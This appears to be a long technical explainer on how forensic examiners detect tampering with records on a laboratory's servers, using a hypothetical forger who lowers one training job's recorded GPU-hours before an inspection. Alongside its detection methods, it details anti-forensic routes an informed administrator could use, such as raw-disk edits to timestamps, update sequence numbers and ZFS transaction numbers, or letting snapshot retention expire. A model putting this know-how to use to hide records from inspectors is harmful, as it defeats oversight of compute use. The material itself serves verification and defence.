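Wagner and colleagues tested how well carving recovers a deleted database after new data has overwritten part of it. They loaded PostgreSQL on a rented cloud machine, deleted its files and overwrote random kilobyte-sized pieces of the disk image. They recovered 90% of the table pages with 10% of the image overwritten, and 75% with 25% overwritten. The tool performed well, but the test did not measure how long a deleted file would last on a working server.

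On a solid-state drive, deleted data may be recoverable for only a few seconds. Flash memory has to erase cells in large groups before reusing them, so the drive works better if the operating system identifies the blocks the file system no longer needs. It does this with a command called TRIM. Many drives then immediately return zeros for those blocks, even if the old charges are still in the cells. Later, during garbage collection, the drive moves any live data out of a group of cells and erases the whole group.

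Some systems send TRIM as soon as a file is deleted, many Linux servers send it once a week, and some storage controllers do not pass it on at all. Most magnetic disks, like those in the 2017 DePaul experiments, have no equivalent, so a deleted file can survive on one for years if nothing overwrites it.

TRIM does not affect a dead row or an outdated index entry inside a live database file, because the file system still marks those blocks as in use. It can, however, lead the drive to erase whole deleted files, such as the old index that PostgreSQL discards in a rebuild. Wagner and colleagues thought an examiner could probably carve that index from a disk image, but recovery is much less likely on a solid-state drive with TRIM.

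Outdated copies of a page that remain in a solid-state drive's cells are hard to reach because the drive's normal interface returns only the newest copy. An examiner would have to read the memory chips directly, and many drives encrypt the data on them.

When the operating system encrypts the whole disk, an examiner needs the key even to recognise a database page. With the key, the examiner can usually decrypt the free space along with everything else. Whoever controls the key can destroy it to make every remnant on the disk unreadable, but an inspector would certainly notice that the laboratory could no longer open its own disk.

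If the laboratory rents its storage from a cloud provider, it sees only a virtual disk. The provider spreads the data over shared hardware and normally clears blocks before another customer can use them. An inspector could copy the virtual disk but would need the provider's help to examine the physical storage. With a managed database service, where the provider runs the engine, customers usually cannot access the database files to carve them for deleted records.

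### What a full rebuild removes and reveals

The most thorough way to clear remnants from the database's files is to export all the current rows and load them into a new database. The new files would contain the forged 1,200 but no dead rows, outdated index entries or discarded pages. In PostgreSQL, every row in the table would normally get the number of the transaction that loaded it, so row 48,213 would no longer have a suspiciously late one. The 12,000 could survive only outside the new files, such as in unallocated space, a backup or an archived write-ahead log.

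Smaller clean-ups are less reliable. When Wagner and colleagues deleted 1,000 scattered rows in PostgreSQL and compacted the table, 16 of them survived. When the deleted rows were adjacent, 854 survived, because their pages had few live rows to move over them. Copies can also persist in a materialized view, a query result that some databases store to save time. In Oracle, such a view still contained all 1,000 rows deleted from the underlying table, and refreshing it left about 50 or 60 of them recoverable.

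A full rebuild is fairly easy to notice. A job table that has been in use for two years should have rows from thousands of different transactions, along with some dead rows and half-empty pages. A freshly loaded table has tightly packed pages and the same transaction number on every row. If the forger also set up a new PostgreSQL installation, its identification number would include its creation time. An administrator can alter all of this data, but faking two years of believable history is much harder than changing one figure.

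A rebuild can have an innocent reason, such as a software upgrade or a move to new hardware. An upgrade would probably affect the laboratory's other databases too, and leave purchase orders or messages between engineers. A rebuild of only the job database, three weeks before the inspection and with no explanation on file, would be a second-order trace, though it would not show which row had changed.

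## File system timestamps and journals

The file system keeps metadata about every file, such as its size, owner, permissions and several timestamps. So if a forger rebuilds the job database, the new files have recent creation dates.

Suppose a line in the scheduler's log for March also gives 12,000 GPU-hours for the job in row 48,213. The laboratory closed the log on 31 March. On 10 June the forger changes the line to match the forged table, and the inspectors arrive on 1 July.

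### The two sets of timestamps in NTFS

NTFS, the standard file system on Windows, has a master file table with at least one entry for every file. Each entry has two sets of four timestamps (Palmbach and Breitinger, 2020, *Artifacts for Detecting Timestamp Manipulation in NTFS on Windows and Their Reliability*). Each set records when the file was created, when its contents last changed, when it was last opened and when its table entry last changed.

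Windows keeps two sets of timestamps for each file. Ordinary programs can change the first set, which includes the dates that users see. The second set is stored with the file's name, and programs cannot set it directly. Windows fills it in when it creates the file, and copies the first set into it when someone renames the file or moves it within the same drive.

If the forger writes a new log in June and backdates it to March, the second set will normally still have June dates. But if the forger edits the existing log, Windows updates only the first set, and the two sets agree once the forger has reset those dates to March. Comparing them is therefore a good way to detect a replaced file but not an edited one.

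The timestamps may also be suspiciously round. NTFS counts time in units of 100 nanoseconds, so the seconds in a timestamp have seven decimal places. Some forgery tools set all seven digits to zero, which would happen by chance in about one in ten million timestamps. Two of the three tools that Palmbach and Breitinger tested filled in all the digits, so this check catches only the cruder tools.

Windows keeps another copy of the first set of timestamps in the index of the folder that contains the file. Palmbach and Breitinger cite a 2014 student project in which writing directly to the disk changed the master file table but not this index. Windows later corrected the mismatch automatically, so an examiner would have to inspect the disk before then to see it.

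### The two NTFS journals

NTFS has a recovery journal, $LogFile, which works much like a database's write-ahead log. Before Windows changes a file's metadata, it records the change and the previous value there, so that it can undo a half-finished operation after a crash. The journal can therefore contain a file's timestamps from before and after a forgery. It contains file contents only for files smaller than about 700 bytes, which fit inside the master file table, so it wouldn't contain the text of a month's scheduler log, which would be far larger.

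The change journal, $UsnJrnl, helps programs such as backup software find files that have changed. Each entry gives the time, the file's name and the type of change, but not the old or new data. The forger's edit on 10 June would create an entry for the change to the log's contents, and resetting the timestamps would create another for the change to its metadata. An examiner would then see that the file's timestamps date its last change to 31 March, but the journal dates it to 10 June.

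*ntfs forensics deep dive* (2026), a practitioners' guide, treats such an entry and a disagreement between the two timestamp sets as independent sources of evidence for the same event. That is reasonable for an ordinary suspect, since most of the ten students studied by Vanini, Gruber and colleagues in *Understanding strategies and challenges of timestamp tampering* (2025) did not know about the change journal. But an informed forger knows about the journal and can access both sources with one administrator account.

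### How long the journals last

Journals are short because the software that normally reads them needs only recent history. Crash recovery needs records from the last few moments before a failure, and a backup program needs the changes since its previous run. NTFS gives the recovery journal a fixed size, typically 64 MB or less, and overwrites the oldest records with new ones. Palmbach and Breitinger cite an estimate that this journal covers two to three hours of normal use.

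The change journal has a size limit too, commonly 32 MB. An entry takes 60 bytes plus two for each character of the file's name, or about 100 bytes for a 20-character name. The journal then holds around 320,000 entries. Creating a file, writing to it and closing it produces about three entries, which gives the following rough estimates:

| Files changed | Time that 32 MB covers | Space needed for three weeks |
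|---|---|---|
| 20,000 a day (a desktop computer) | 5 days | 130 MB |
| 1 a second | 30 hours | 540 MB |
| 10 a second (a busy server) | 3 hours | 5.4 GB |
| 100 a second | 18 minutes | 54 GB |

At any of these rates, the entries from 10 June would be gone by 1 July. How long entries last depends more on the number of files than on the amount of data, because Windows combines repeated writes to a file that stays open. A server that does little except run a database might therefore keep its entries much longer. But the journal is nearly useless for the job table, because the engine holds that file open all day and Windows combines the writes to it.

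When the change journal reaches its size limit, Windows releases the oldest part. Carving can sometimes recover entries from the freed space, though TRIM may prevent this on a solid-state drive.

### A number that outlasts the journal

For each file, the master file table stores the number of the latest change-journal entry about that file. This number is more durable than the entry itself. The numbers are positions in the journal, so they rise over time, and an examiner can use them like the log sequence numbers on PostgreSQL's pages.

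Suppose the server changes ten files a second, which adds about 260 MB a day to the journal. On 1 July, the number stored for the March log is 5.4 GB behind the newest entry, so the log last changed about 21 days earlier, around 10 June. If the laboratory closed its other March logs on the same day and has not changed them since, their numbers should be about 24 GB behind. The journal no longer has the entry for the June change, but the file's metadata still records where it was.

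Programs that set timestamps do not set the update sequence number (USN) that Windows stores for each file. An administrator can clear it by deleting the change journal, but Windows then resets the USN of every file on the drive, which an examiner would notice. Someone who edits the disk while Windows is not running can change a single file's USN directly in the master file table, without adding entries to the change journal or the NTFS log ($LogFile).

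A high number is weaker evidence than a journal entry because it does not show the type of change. A permissions update on the March log would also raise the number.

### Timestamps and the journal in ext4

On ext4, a common Linux file system, each file has an inode, a record of the file's metadata other than its name. The inode's four main timestamps record when the file was last accessed, when its contents last changed (the modified time), when the inode itself last changed (the change time) and when the file was created.

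A file's owner can set the modified time to any date, but Linux takes the change time from the system clock, and ordinary programs can't choose it. The edit on 10 June would set both to that day. If the forger then moved the modified time back to 31 March, that would change the inode, so Linux would update the change time again. The log would then have a modified time in March and a change time in June.

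An administrator can alter a file's change time by writing to the inode directly with low-level tools. The change time therefore limits what ordinary users and careless administrators can hide, but not what an informed forger can hide.

Like the NTFS recovery journal, ext4's journal exists for crash recovery and normally contains only metadata. It stores whole 4-kilobyte blocks, each of which usually holds 16 inodes, so a change to one file also puts copies of up to 15 neighboring inodes into the journal, with their timestamps at that moment. This helps an examiner because an earlier version of the March log's inode might survive there for a while, even if the log had not changed for months.

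The journal on a large ext4 file system is usually 1 GB, or about 262,000 blocks. Linux writes changed metadata to it every five seconds by default. If each write takes 200 blocks, new entries will start overwriting the oldest in less than two hours. Ext4 has no equivalent of the NTFS change journal, though an administrator can set up Linux's audit service to record changes to chosen files.

### Position on disk

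A file's location on disk can be evidence that its timestamp is wrong. Vanini and colleagues describe this kind of inference, which forensic scientists call digital stratigraphy, after the study of rock layers. Some file systems place each new file after the previous one, so older files tend to have lower addresses. If a log dated March sits among files from June, somebody may have replaced the original and backdated the copy.

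A log that grew slowly throughout March is likely to be in many pieces, with other files from that month between them, while a version written all at once in June would probably be in one piece. This comparison also works on solid-state drives, because the examiner uses the file system's block numbers, not the physical memory cells.

The method depends heavily on how the file system chooses free space. Palmbach and Breitinger considered a related technique from 2008, which looks for backdated files by checking the order of their entries in the master file table. They could not find the original tool, and the order of their four test files matched neither the dates nor the forgeries. Windows puts a new file in the first free entry, so old and new entries soon become mixed on a server that constantly creates and deletes files.

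An edit in place generally leaves the file where it was, and position then reveals nothing. (Copy-on-write file systems, which put changed data in a new location, are an exception.)

### Tests of forgery tools

Palmbach and Breitinger created four text files on a Windows 10 virtual machine. They left one alone and changed the timestamps of the others with three different tools. They then looked for evidence in the two NTFS journals and three other places:

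- prefetch files, which Windows creates to speed up programs it has run before
- link files, the shortcuts Windows makes when someone opens a document
- the Windows event logs, which record logins among other things

The change journal revealed all three forgeries because it recorded a metadata change to each file on the afternoon of 2 March 2019, while the files' timestamps showed 1 March. Windows had also updated each forgery tool's prefetch file in the same second that the forged file changed, which linked the tool to the change. The recovery journal held the old and new timestamps for only one of the three files.

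In the second half of the experiment, Palmbach and Breitinger tried to remove the evidence, and managed to delete or displace the useful data in all five places. Some of these actions left new traces. Windows logged the deletion of the change journal, and clearing an event log created an event with the time and the user's name. They concluded that none of the five was consistently reliable, and recommended using them together.

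Detection was easier in the test, in some ways, than it would be for an examiner at the laboratory. The disk was copied soon after the forgeries, when even the short journals still covered them. The comparison with login times assumes that files change only when somebody is logged in, which is not true of a server that runs jobs all night. Windows Server also does not normally create prefetch files for applications.

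In *Time for Truth*, Galhuber and Luh (2021) tested seven forgery tools and their own PowerShell script on NTFS. They report in *Timestamp Patterns in Windows Forensics* that they could detect the forgery in all cases but one and often identify the tool. Vanini and colleagues add that only one of the tools could change every timestamp. These results are encouraging if the forger picks a tool at random, but an informed forger would test the tools first and use the one that worked.

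Galhuber and Luh also found that different programs leave different patterns in the eight timestamps. For instance, they could tell whether someone had opened a file in a particular text editor or on the command line. If only the scheduler should have written to the March log, a text editor's pattern in the log's timestamps would be a second-order trace.

However, such patterns go out of date. In *Analysis of Timestamp Manipulation Detection Tools*, Santos (2024) ran six tests with Microsoft Office files on Windows 11, and only one result came close to the patterns from 2021.

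For Linux, the SANS Institute's *Breaking Time* (2025) tested four methods on Ubuntu virtual machines, comparing complete disk images from before and after each forgery. The results for ext3, an older relative of ext4, and for ext4 were as follows:

| Method | Timestamps changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The standard touch command | Access and modified times | Creation and change times do not fit |
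| Copying with the original timestamps | Neither the creation time nor the change time | Creation and change times do not fit |
| A low-level file system tool | All except the modified time | The running system and the raw disk show different timestamps |
| Changing the system clock | All four, as seen on the running system | A system log with the false date, and a record that automatic clock-setting stopped |

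FAT32, a simple file system common on memory sticks, has no equivalent low-level tool, so forging a creation date on it required a combination of methods.

The low-level tool is the most worrying for an inspection because the system logs contained no sign of its use. Linux keeps inodes in memory, so ordinary commands still showed the old timestamps while a copy of the raw disk had the forged ones. An inspector could look for this mismatch by comparing the two before anyone restarts the server, but three weeks after the edit, a restart may already have removed it.

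A copied file often has a modified time earlier than its creation time, because the copy is new but keeps the date when its contents last changed. The SANS Institute also suggests that this pattern could be a warning sign, which seems too strong.

### Innocent causes of the same contradictions

Bouma, Jonker and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Timelines*, measured how 11 ordinary file operations affect the eight NTFS timestamps in Windows versions from XP to 11. Several of these operations produce timestamps that an examiner might mistake for forgeries.

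Moving a file from another drive, for example, keeps the original creation date in the first set of timestamps but puts the date of the move in the second. If the laboratory moved its March logs to a new drive in June, each would look like a file created in June and backdated to March.

Saving a document can have a similar effect. Many programs write the new version to a temporary file, delete the old file and give the temporary file the old file's name. If this happens within about 15 seconds, Windows assigns the old creation date to the new file, so that users don't see it as a new document. The second set of timestamps can still contain the temporary file's creation date.

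| Contradiction | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| The two NTFS sets have different creation dates | A move from another drive, or a program that saves through a temporary file |
| A timestamp has no fraction of a second | A copy from a memory stick, or a file from an archive such as a ZIP |
| The modified time is earlier than the creation time | An ordinary copy |
| The ext4 change time is much later than the modified time | A new name, new permissions or a restored backup |
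| The change journal has a later date than the file | Backup or archive software that put the original timestamps back |
| An old file sits among newer ones on disk | Defragmentation or a restored backup |

Timestamp details can sometimes distinguish these cases from forgery. Bouma and colleagues found that when someone copies a file from a FAT-formatted memory stick, Windows rounds the modified time to an even number of seconds but records the creation time at full precision. A crude forgery tool would round both times.

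Bouma and colleagues automated this reasoning. Their program works backwards from a file's eight timestamps to find every sequence of ordinary operations that could have produced them, and treats forgery as a possible explanation only if no ordinary operation fits. It covers basic operations but not the behavior of particular applications, and this omission mattered a lot when Santos tested the program.

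Santos set up a Windows 11 virtual machine with many ordinary files and one whose timestamps he had changed to August 1999. The program flagged the forged file but also 52,698 others, about 8% of the 678,366 entries it examined. It also reported that a spreadsheet might have come from a FAT drive, although the test had not involved one.

Santos also tried two versions of another program, NTFS Log Tracker. The older version missed the forgery. The newer one uses methods that Oh, Lee and Hwang (2024) describe in *Forensic Detection of Timestamp Manipulation for Digital Forensic Investigation*. It gave only five warnings, including one that a forgery tool had run, but it did not detect the altered timestamps. In this test the second-order trace was much easier to use than the first-order one, but the test used a single forged file, so it can't establish how often either program succeeds.

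An inspector checking a particular file has an easier task than a program searching a whole disk. They can compare the March log with the logs for February and April. Moving to a new drive or restoring a backup would normally affect all three and leave some record, such as a backup report. If only the March log has a change time of 10 June, the laboratory should have to explain why. But if the laboratory restored the whole folder that day, all the logs will have similar change times, and the inspector will need an older copy of the March log to tell whether its contents changed.

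## Snapshots, backups and earlier versions

If a copy of the March log made on 9 June lists 12,000 GPU-hours for a job and the current log lists 1,200, somebody changed the line after 9 June. An examiner can establish this just by comparing the two files.

An earlier copy is stronger evidence than a remnant. A dead row containing 12,000 might come from a cancelled transaction, and carving may not show when the row was current. A dated copy of the whole database shows what a query would have returned on that date. It also includes the surrounding rows, which the examiner can use to check that the copy is genuine.

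### How a copy-on-write file system keeps old data

NTFS and ext4 usually write a file's new data over its old data. ZFS, which is common on storage servers, and Btrfs, a Linux file system, are copy-on-write, which means they write changed data to free blocks and leave the old blocks unchanged.

ZFS arranges its blocks in a tree. The lowest blocks contain data, the ones above them contain pointers, and a single root block is at the top. Ahrens (2019), in *How ZFS Snapshots Really Work*, describes how a change moves up this tree. For the forger's edit to the March log, the steps would be:

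1. ZFS writes the changed part of the log, with the figure 1,200, to a free block. The old block still contains 12,000.
2. It writes a new version of the block that pointed to the old data, and does the same at every level above.
3. It writes a new root block. Programs that open the log now see 1,200.
4. If no snapshot uses the old blocks, ZFS marks them as free.

ZFS saves changes in numbered batches called transaction groups, normally one every five seconds. Each pointer to a block includes the number of the group that wrote that block.

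ZFS takes a snapshot by keeping the file system's current root block. This is almost instant and initially takes up very little space, because the snapshot and the live files share all their blocks. When somebody later changes a file, ZFS keeps the old block if it dates from before the latest snapshot, and frees it only after someone has deleted every snapshot that includes it. A snapshot from the night before the edit would preserve the entire March log, including the 12,000.

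### Comparing two snapshots

ZFS can use transaction numbers to compare snapshots quickly. Any change to a file produces new blocks all the way up the tree, so if a pointer block is older than the earlier snapshot, nothing below it has changed since that snapshot, and ZFS can skip the whole branch.

OpenZFS (2022) documents a command that lists the files created, deleted, renamed or modified between a snapshot and a later one. Comparing the nightly snapshots from just before and just after the edit would list the March log, even if the forger had reset its modified time. That alone would be suspicious, because a closed log should not change.

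The job table changes every day, so its file would be on every list. The examiner would have to open both copies of the database on a separate machine and compare the rows for jobs that had finished before the earlier snapshot. Those rows should match, apart from documented corrections. A snapshot of a running database resembles a disk after a power failure, but PostgreSQL can repair it by replaying the write-ahead log if the snapshot captured the log and the data files at the same moment.

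### How long the snapshots cover an edit

Suppose the laboratory takes a snapshot every midnight and deletes it after 30 days. The forger edits the log and the table at noon on 10 June. The last snapshot with the true figure is the one taken 12 hours earlier.

| Inspection at noon on | Oldest snapshot | Snapshots with 12,000 | Snapshots with 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 2 June | 9 | 21 |
| 5 July | 6 June | 5 | 25 |
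| 9 July | 10 June | 1 | 29 |
| 11 July | 12 June | 0 | 30 |

Inspectors who arrive on 1 July, 21 days after the edit, will find nine snapshots with the true figure, which contradicts the laboratory's records. If they arrive ten days later, all 30 snapshots will contain the forged figure. The laboratory's normal schedule will have removed the true one without anyone deleting a snapshot early. Snapshots taken after the edit are therefore no evidence that the record is genuine, however many there are.

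The laboratory has to keep each snapshot for N days plus the interval between snapshots to be sure of catching an edit made N days before an inspection. Nightly snapshots can also miss an edit. If a job finished at two in the afternoon and somebody changed its record at five, every snapshot of that record would contain the false figure.

### Transaction numbers and forged dates

On 11 July, an examiner could still tell from the transaction numbers that the March log had changed. ZFS writes about 17,280 transaction groups a day at the normal rate. Blocks written on 31 March should be about 1.8 million groups behind the newest one, but a block written on 10 June would be only about 540,000 behind. The rate varies, so the examiner would check it against the surviving snapshots, which have both dates and transaction numbers.

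The pattern within the file could also be revealing. ZFS normally divides large files into blocks of 128 KB, and a log that grew throughout March should have numbers spread over the month. Changing a few characters in place would leave one June block among the March ones. Saving the file from a text editor would probably give all its blocks nearly the same June number. (Copying the file or restoring it from a backup would do this too.)

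In *Forensic Timeline Analysis of ZFS*, Leigh and Shi (2014) tested whether transaction numbers could expose forged timestamps. They set up 22 combinations of disks and redundancy settings and simulated the file activity of an office network. They then either turned the system clock back an hour for ten seconds or set one file's timestamps back an hour. Comparing block numbers with modified times exposed the forgery in every tampering experiment. But in two of the 76 experiments, an overnight correction to a fast clock made genuine timestamps look forged.

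Old root blocks were much less useful. An old root can give access to the whole file system as it was a few minutes earlier, but ZFS writes a new one every five seconds and keeps only 128, so each lasts 10.6 minutes. They lasted between 25 minutes and 2.4 hours on pools (groups of disks that ZFS manages together) with at least four disks and no redundancy.

Portland State University's *ZFS Forensics* argues that an attacker cannot change a block's transaction number without rewriting the block, which gives it a new number. This is true of live editing, but Leigh and Shi point out that someone who edits the raw disk could insert an old number and correct the checksums in the blocks above it. These checksums, like InnoDB's, use no secret key. If no plausible old number is available, the forger might have to recreate the whole pool, and the new pool could have suspiciously little fragmentation.

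### Recovering earlier versions from Btrfs

Btrfs works similarly and calls its transaction numbers generations. In *Forensic Analysis of Multiple Device BTRFS Configurations Using the Sleuth Kit*, Hilgert, Lambertz and Yang (2018) added Btrfs support to a widely used forensic toolkit and tried it on a five-disk file system. They found three deleted files in a two-week-old snapshot and recovered a deleted image by reading the file system from its previous root.

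Btrfs lists only four recent roots, which cover about two minutes at its default interval of 30 seconds. Older metadata may remain on the disk, but without a root it is hard to interpret. In an experiment described in Forensic Focus' *ReclaiMe's Research*, a data-recovery company changed a file on Btrfs and found at least four outdated metadata blocks. The company warns that an examiner generally cannot determine the correct timestamps from such blocks if the file system is damaged or someone has deleted the file. A snapshot avoids this problem because its root leads to a consistent set of blocks.

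Unlike ZFS snapshots, Btrfs snapshots are writable by default, and an administrator can make a read-only one writable. A forger could therefore change the 12,000 in the snapshot as well. The edit would create blocks with a later generation number than the snapshot's own, so an examiner should check for such blocks before trusting the snapshot.

Hilgert and colleagues also removed one disk from a three-disk Btrfs file system. The standard Btrfs tools could no longer read most file contents, but their own software recovered about two-thirds of the data. Losing a disk shortly before an inspection would therefore not necessarily prevent an examination.

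### Windows shadow copies

Windows can take snapshots, called shadow copies, of an NTFS drive. Before a program changes a 16-kilobyte block, Windows copies the old contents to a file called a store. A separate catalogue lists the snapshots and their creation dates. To show an earlier version of a log, Windows combines the saved blocks with the unchanged ones on the drive.

Shadow copies do not always include the files an inspector needs. For Internet Initiative Japan's *VSS Does Not Protect User Data*, researchers saved ten PDF files, took a snapshot, deleted the files and tried to restore them. All ten were intact on Windows 7 but corrupted on Windows 10, where the default settings limit shadow copies of the system drive largely to Windows' own files. The server editions they tested did not have this problem. All versions delete the oldest snapshot when the space set aside for shadow copies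 runs out.

Deleting a shadow copy does not immediately destroy the saved data. Kobayashi and Suzuki (2018), in *Reconstruct the World From Vanished Shadow*, found that Windows blanked almost the whole catalogue but left the stores nearly intact. They wrote a tool to carve the stores and build a new catalogue, and tested it on 30 files of up to 15 megabytes in three situations:

- They deleted the snapshots.
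- They deleted the snapshots and the files, then copied about 250 megabytes of other data to the drive and deleted it.
- They ran ransomware, which encrypted the files.

Their tool restored every file in all three tests. Only one of the three other programs they tried restored any files. An older version of it succeeded in the simplest test, but a newer version failed. On a Windows 7 machine that had been in use for a month, they also recovered a snapshot older than the three that Windows still listed. These results don't show how long a deleted store would last on a busy server, where new data might overwrite it within hours.

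The creation dates were lost with the catalogue, so the tool can only estimate the order of the snapshots from their positions on the drive. An examiner who recovered a March log containing the figure 12,000 would need another way to date the snapshot, such as finding the last entry in a log that was still in use at the time.

### Backups and object stores

A snapshot is usually on the same disks as the live data, while a backup is a separate copy, often on another server or on tape. A database backup may be an export of the current rows, which an examiner can search for job 48,213. It may instead be a copy of the database's files, which also includes indexes and dead rows. An examiner can replay an archived write-ahead log starting from this second kind of backup.

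Backup software keeps a catalogue of what it copied, when, and where it stored the copy. If the catalogue lists a full backup on 7 June that nobody can find, the inspector can ask for that specific backup. Many backups contain only the changes since the previous one, so removing one can make later ones unusable. An administrator may be able to alter the catalogue too, but might overlook a nightly email report or a tape company's collection receipt.

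Cloud object stores, which hold files as named objects, can also keep earlier versions. If versioning is on in Amazon's S3 service and someone uploads a new March log over the old one, S3 makes the new log the current version and keeps the old one. Amazon assigns the upload time, so the customer cannot backdate the new version. An ordinary deletion only adds a marker that hides the object.

However, a customer with the right permission can permanently delete a chosen version, and expiry rules can do so automatically. The object's list of versions won't show that one is missing. An access log might record the deletion, but Amazon doesn't log operations on individual objects by default. If the laboratory runs its own object store, its administrators control the upload times as well.

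### Version-control history

Programmers keep earlier versions of their code in systems such as Git, which records each set of changes as a commit. The laboratory might use Git for the settings of its training jobs, such as the assignment of 500 chips to the job in row 48,213. A commit's identifier is a digest of its contents, its date and the identifiers of the commits directly before it. If someone changes an old commit, that commit and every later one built on it get new identifiers.

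A rewritten Git history is internally consistent, so someone who sees only the new version cannot tell that it has changed. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) compared successive copies of 111 million public repositories in an outside archive. In 1.22 million of them (1.1%), at least one commit in an earlier copy was missing from a later one.

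*Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (Mockus, 2026) used an outside log of uploads to the code-hosting site GitHub and found apparent rewrites in 25.47% of 78 million repositories. The two studies covered different repositories, but part of the difference in their results is probably because the log recorded uploads as they happened, while the archive visited each repository only periodically and missed anything that programmers added and removed between visits. Gaps in the log can also look like rewrites, but Mockus found that only about 441,000 of the 166.7 million apparent rewrites spanned an outage.

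Most rewriting is probably innocent. In the study by Rapaport and colleagues, about 38% of the alterations were in proposed changes, which programmers routinely tidy before adding them to a project. Some cases were closer to retroactive editing. In 32,169 repositories, somebody had altered, moved or removed licence files in the history of the main branch. Some of these changes replaced one licence with another, so a new user would see no sign that the old terms had ever applied.

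A laboratory's engineers often have full copies of a repository on their own computers. Any copy from before 10 June would expose a rewrite, unless the forger could access that copy too.

### What deleting a snapshot leaves behind

At noon on 10 June, all 30 ZFS snapshots contain the true figure. If the forger deletes them that afternoon, inspectors on 1 July will find 21 snapshots instead of the scheduled 30, and none from before the edit.

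ZFS also keeps a history of the administrative commands used on each pool, including snapshot deletions. According to Oracle's *Displaying ZFS Storage Pool Command History*, nobody can switch this history off, and it survives restarts. OpenZFS's *zpool-history(8)* (2022) describes an option to show which user ran each command and on which machine. If a system normally deletes one snapshot a night, 30 deletions in one afternoon would stand out.

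In Oracle's version, the history can grow to 32 MB, and new entries eventually overwrite old ones. If each entry takes 500 bytes, it holds about 64,000 entries. A server that creates and deletes hourly snapshots of 20 file systems, with a separate command for each, would fill it in 67 days. A server that takes only nightly snapshots of one file system would take decades to fill it.

Btrfs has no comparable command history, but it numbers its snapshots in order. The three snapshots in the study by Hilgert and colleagues were numbered 259, 260 and 261. Deleting number 260 would leave a gap, though routine deletions also leave gaps.

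An administrator may have a good reason to delete snapshots early, such as needing to free up disk space quickly. Snapshots can be large, taking up 300 GB of a 1,000 GB file system in one of Ahrens's examples. The laboratory's monitoring data should show whether the disks were nearly full on 10 June.

A forger might also try to replace the deleted snapshots with false ones. ZFS would give each one a current transaction number, even if the forger had turned back the clock to fake its date. An informed forger could change that number and the pool history by editing the raw disk, because the laboratory controls the storage that holds both. If the laboratory sends each night's snapshot to another machine, the true figure may survive there, depending on who administers that machine and whether a lock prevents them from deleting the copies.

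## Gaps in log sequences and rotation

If a forger changes a job's recorded usage from 12,000 GPU-hours to 1,200, every row number in the job table stays intact. Deleting the job instead leaves a gap between rows 48,212 and 48,214. An examiner can see the gap without a snapshot or a remnant of the old data, but then has to work out whether somebody deleted a row or the database skipped a number.

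### How log rotation works

A log that grew forever would fill the disk, so administrators rotate it. A program closes the log at a set size or age, starts a new one and eventually deletes the old one. On Linux this program is often logrotate, which normally runs once a day, according to its manual page, *logrotate(8)*. Suppose an administrator has told it to rotate the server's login log every week, compress the old files and keep five of them. Each week it does the following:

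1. It adds one to the number of every old file, so file 1 becomes file 2.
2. It renames the current log as file 1 and starts an empty log. (It can also use dates instead of numbers.)
3. It compresses the old file to save space.
4. It deletes the file that would have become number 6.

Logrotate would delete the login log covering 10 June, the day of the forgery, between 15 and 22 July, so inspectors who arrived on 1 July should find it. If the forger had deleted it, they might find files 1, 2, 4 and 5, with file 3 missing. Each later rotation would move the gap up one number, and by 22 July it would have disappeared, leaving a normal set of five files. A missing file is therefore noticeable only until logrotate would have deleted it anyway.

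Rotation and numbering create several regularities that an edit can break, though each has innocent exceptions:

| Regularity | How an edit may break it | Innocent exception |
|---|---|---|
| Record numbers are consecutive | Deleting a record leaves a missing number | A failed transaction uses up a number |
| File numbers or dates are unbroken | Deleting a file leaves a hole | An administrator removes old logs to free space |
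| Line order matches time order | An inserted or redated line is out of place | The computer corrects its clock |
| File sizes are steady | Removing lines makes one file unusually small | An administrator forces an early rotation |
| One event writes matching entries to several logs | The forger edits only some of them | The logs have different retention periods |

File size is most useful when the rotation rule depends on it. If logrotate rotates a log only when it exceeds 100 kilobytes, every rotated file should be larger than that once decompressed. A 97-kilobyte file may have lost some lines.

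### What counts as a gap

A gap is one or more positions that a log's numbering has passed but that hold no record. The positions can be record numbers, file numbers or dates in file names. A number that the database skipped counts as a gap even though no record ever had it.

A silent period is a stretch of time without entries. It does not necessarily contain a gap, and the two are hard to tell apart in a plain text log without record numbers. If a log averages one entry every ten minutes at random times, a two-hour silence should occur about once in three years, so an examiner would want it explained. But deleting a single line would typically leave a silence of about 20 minutes, which is unremarkable. Real activity also comes in bursts, so long silences are more common than this estimate suggests.

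The systemd journal, the main system log on many Linux computers, makes the distinction easier. The manual page *sd_journal_get_seqnum(3)* explains that the journal numbers its entries consecutively and continues the series when it rotates to a new file. Systemd's *Journal File Format* adds that each file's header contains the numbers and times of its first and last entries. If one file ends at entry 812,400 and the next surviving file starts at 845,017, then 32,616 entries are missing, and the two headers show when the gap began and ended.

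| | Record numbers | Files | Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing record | A jump within a file | All present | Often no visible break |
| Missing file | A jump between two files | A hole in the series | A break as long as the file covered |
| Silent period | No jump | All present, though one may be empty | A break |

An examiner has to collect all the journal files before checking the sequence numbers for gaps, because the journal often writes to several files in parallel, such as one for each user, and each file contains only some of the numbers. Entries can also get new numbers when the journal moves them from temporary to permanent storage.

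Each entry also includes an identifier for the current boot and a second clock reading that does not depend on the date. If the machine was off during a gap in the entries, the identifier differs before and after the gap. Consecutive sequence numbers do not prove that the journal was working throughout, because it assigns a number only when it writes an entry to disk. Events that occur while the journal is switched off never get a number.

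### Dating an entry without a timestamp

Record numbers and line positions can also help date an entry. If row 48,212 dates from 14:02 and row 48,214 from 14:09, the scheduler probably created row 48,213 between those times, whatever date the row now contains. *Beyond timestamps* (Dreier, Vanini and colleagues, 2024) calls this implicit timing information and argues that it is harder to forge than a timestamp, because it is usually a by-product of how the software works and a forger may not know that it reveals anything about time.

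Their method first treats each source of order, such as row numbers or timestamps, as a separate series. When a row contains both a row number and a timestamp, the examiner treats them as referring to the same moment, which connects the two series. The examiner can also record that one event must have come before another, such as a web server sending a page before the browser added it to its history. A program combines these relations and looks for cycles, in which an event would have to precede itself.

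Dreier and colleagues illustrate this with a teaching case in which a suspect claimed to have been watching YouTube at the time of an attempted murder. The Firefox browser's history included these entries from 26 May 2016:

| Entry number | Time of visit |
|---|---|
| 338 | 19:49:05 |
| 373 | 19:47:26 |
| 378 | 19:47:39 |

Entry 338 should be the oldest, but it has the latest time. The clock must have gone back by at least 99 seconds between entries 338 and 373. In the case, the suspect had changed the clock to create an alibi. The prototype took up to two minutes to analyse about 800 values. It would need to be much faster to handle all of a laboratory's logs, but an examiner could run it on the logs from the few days around a suspicious job.

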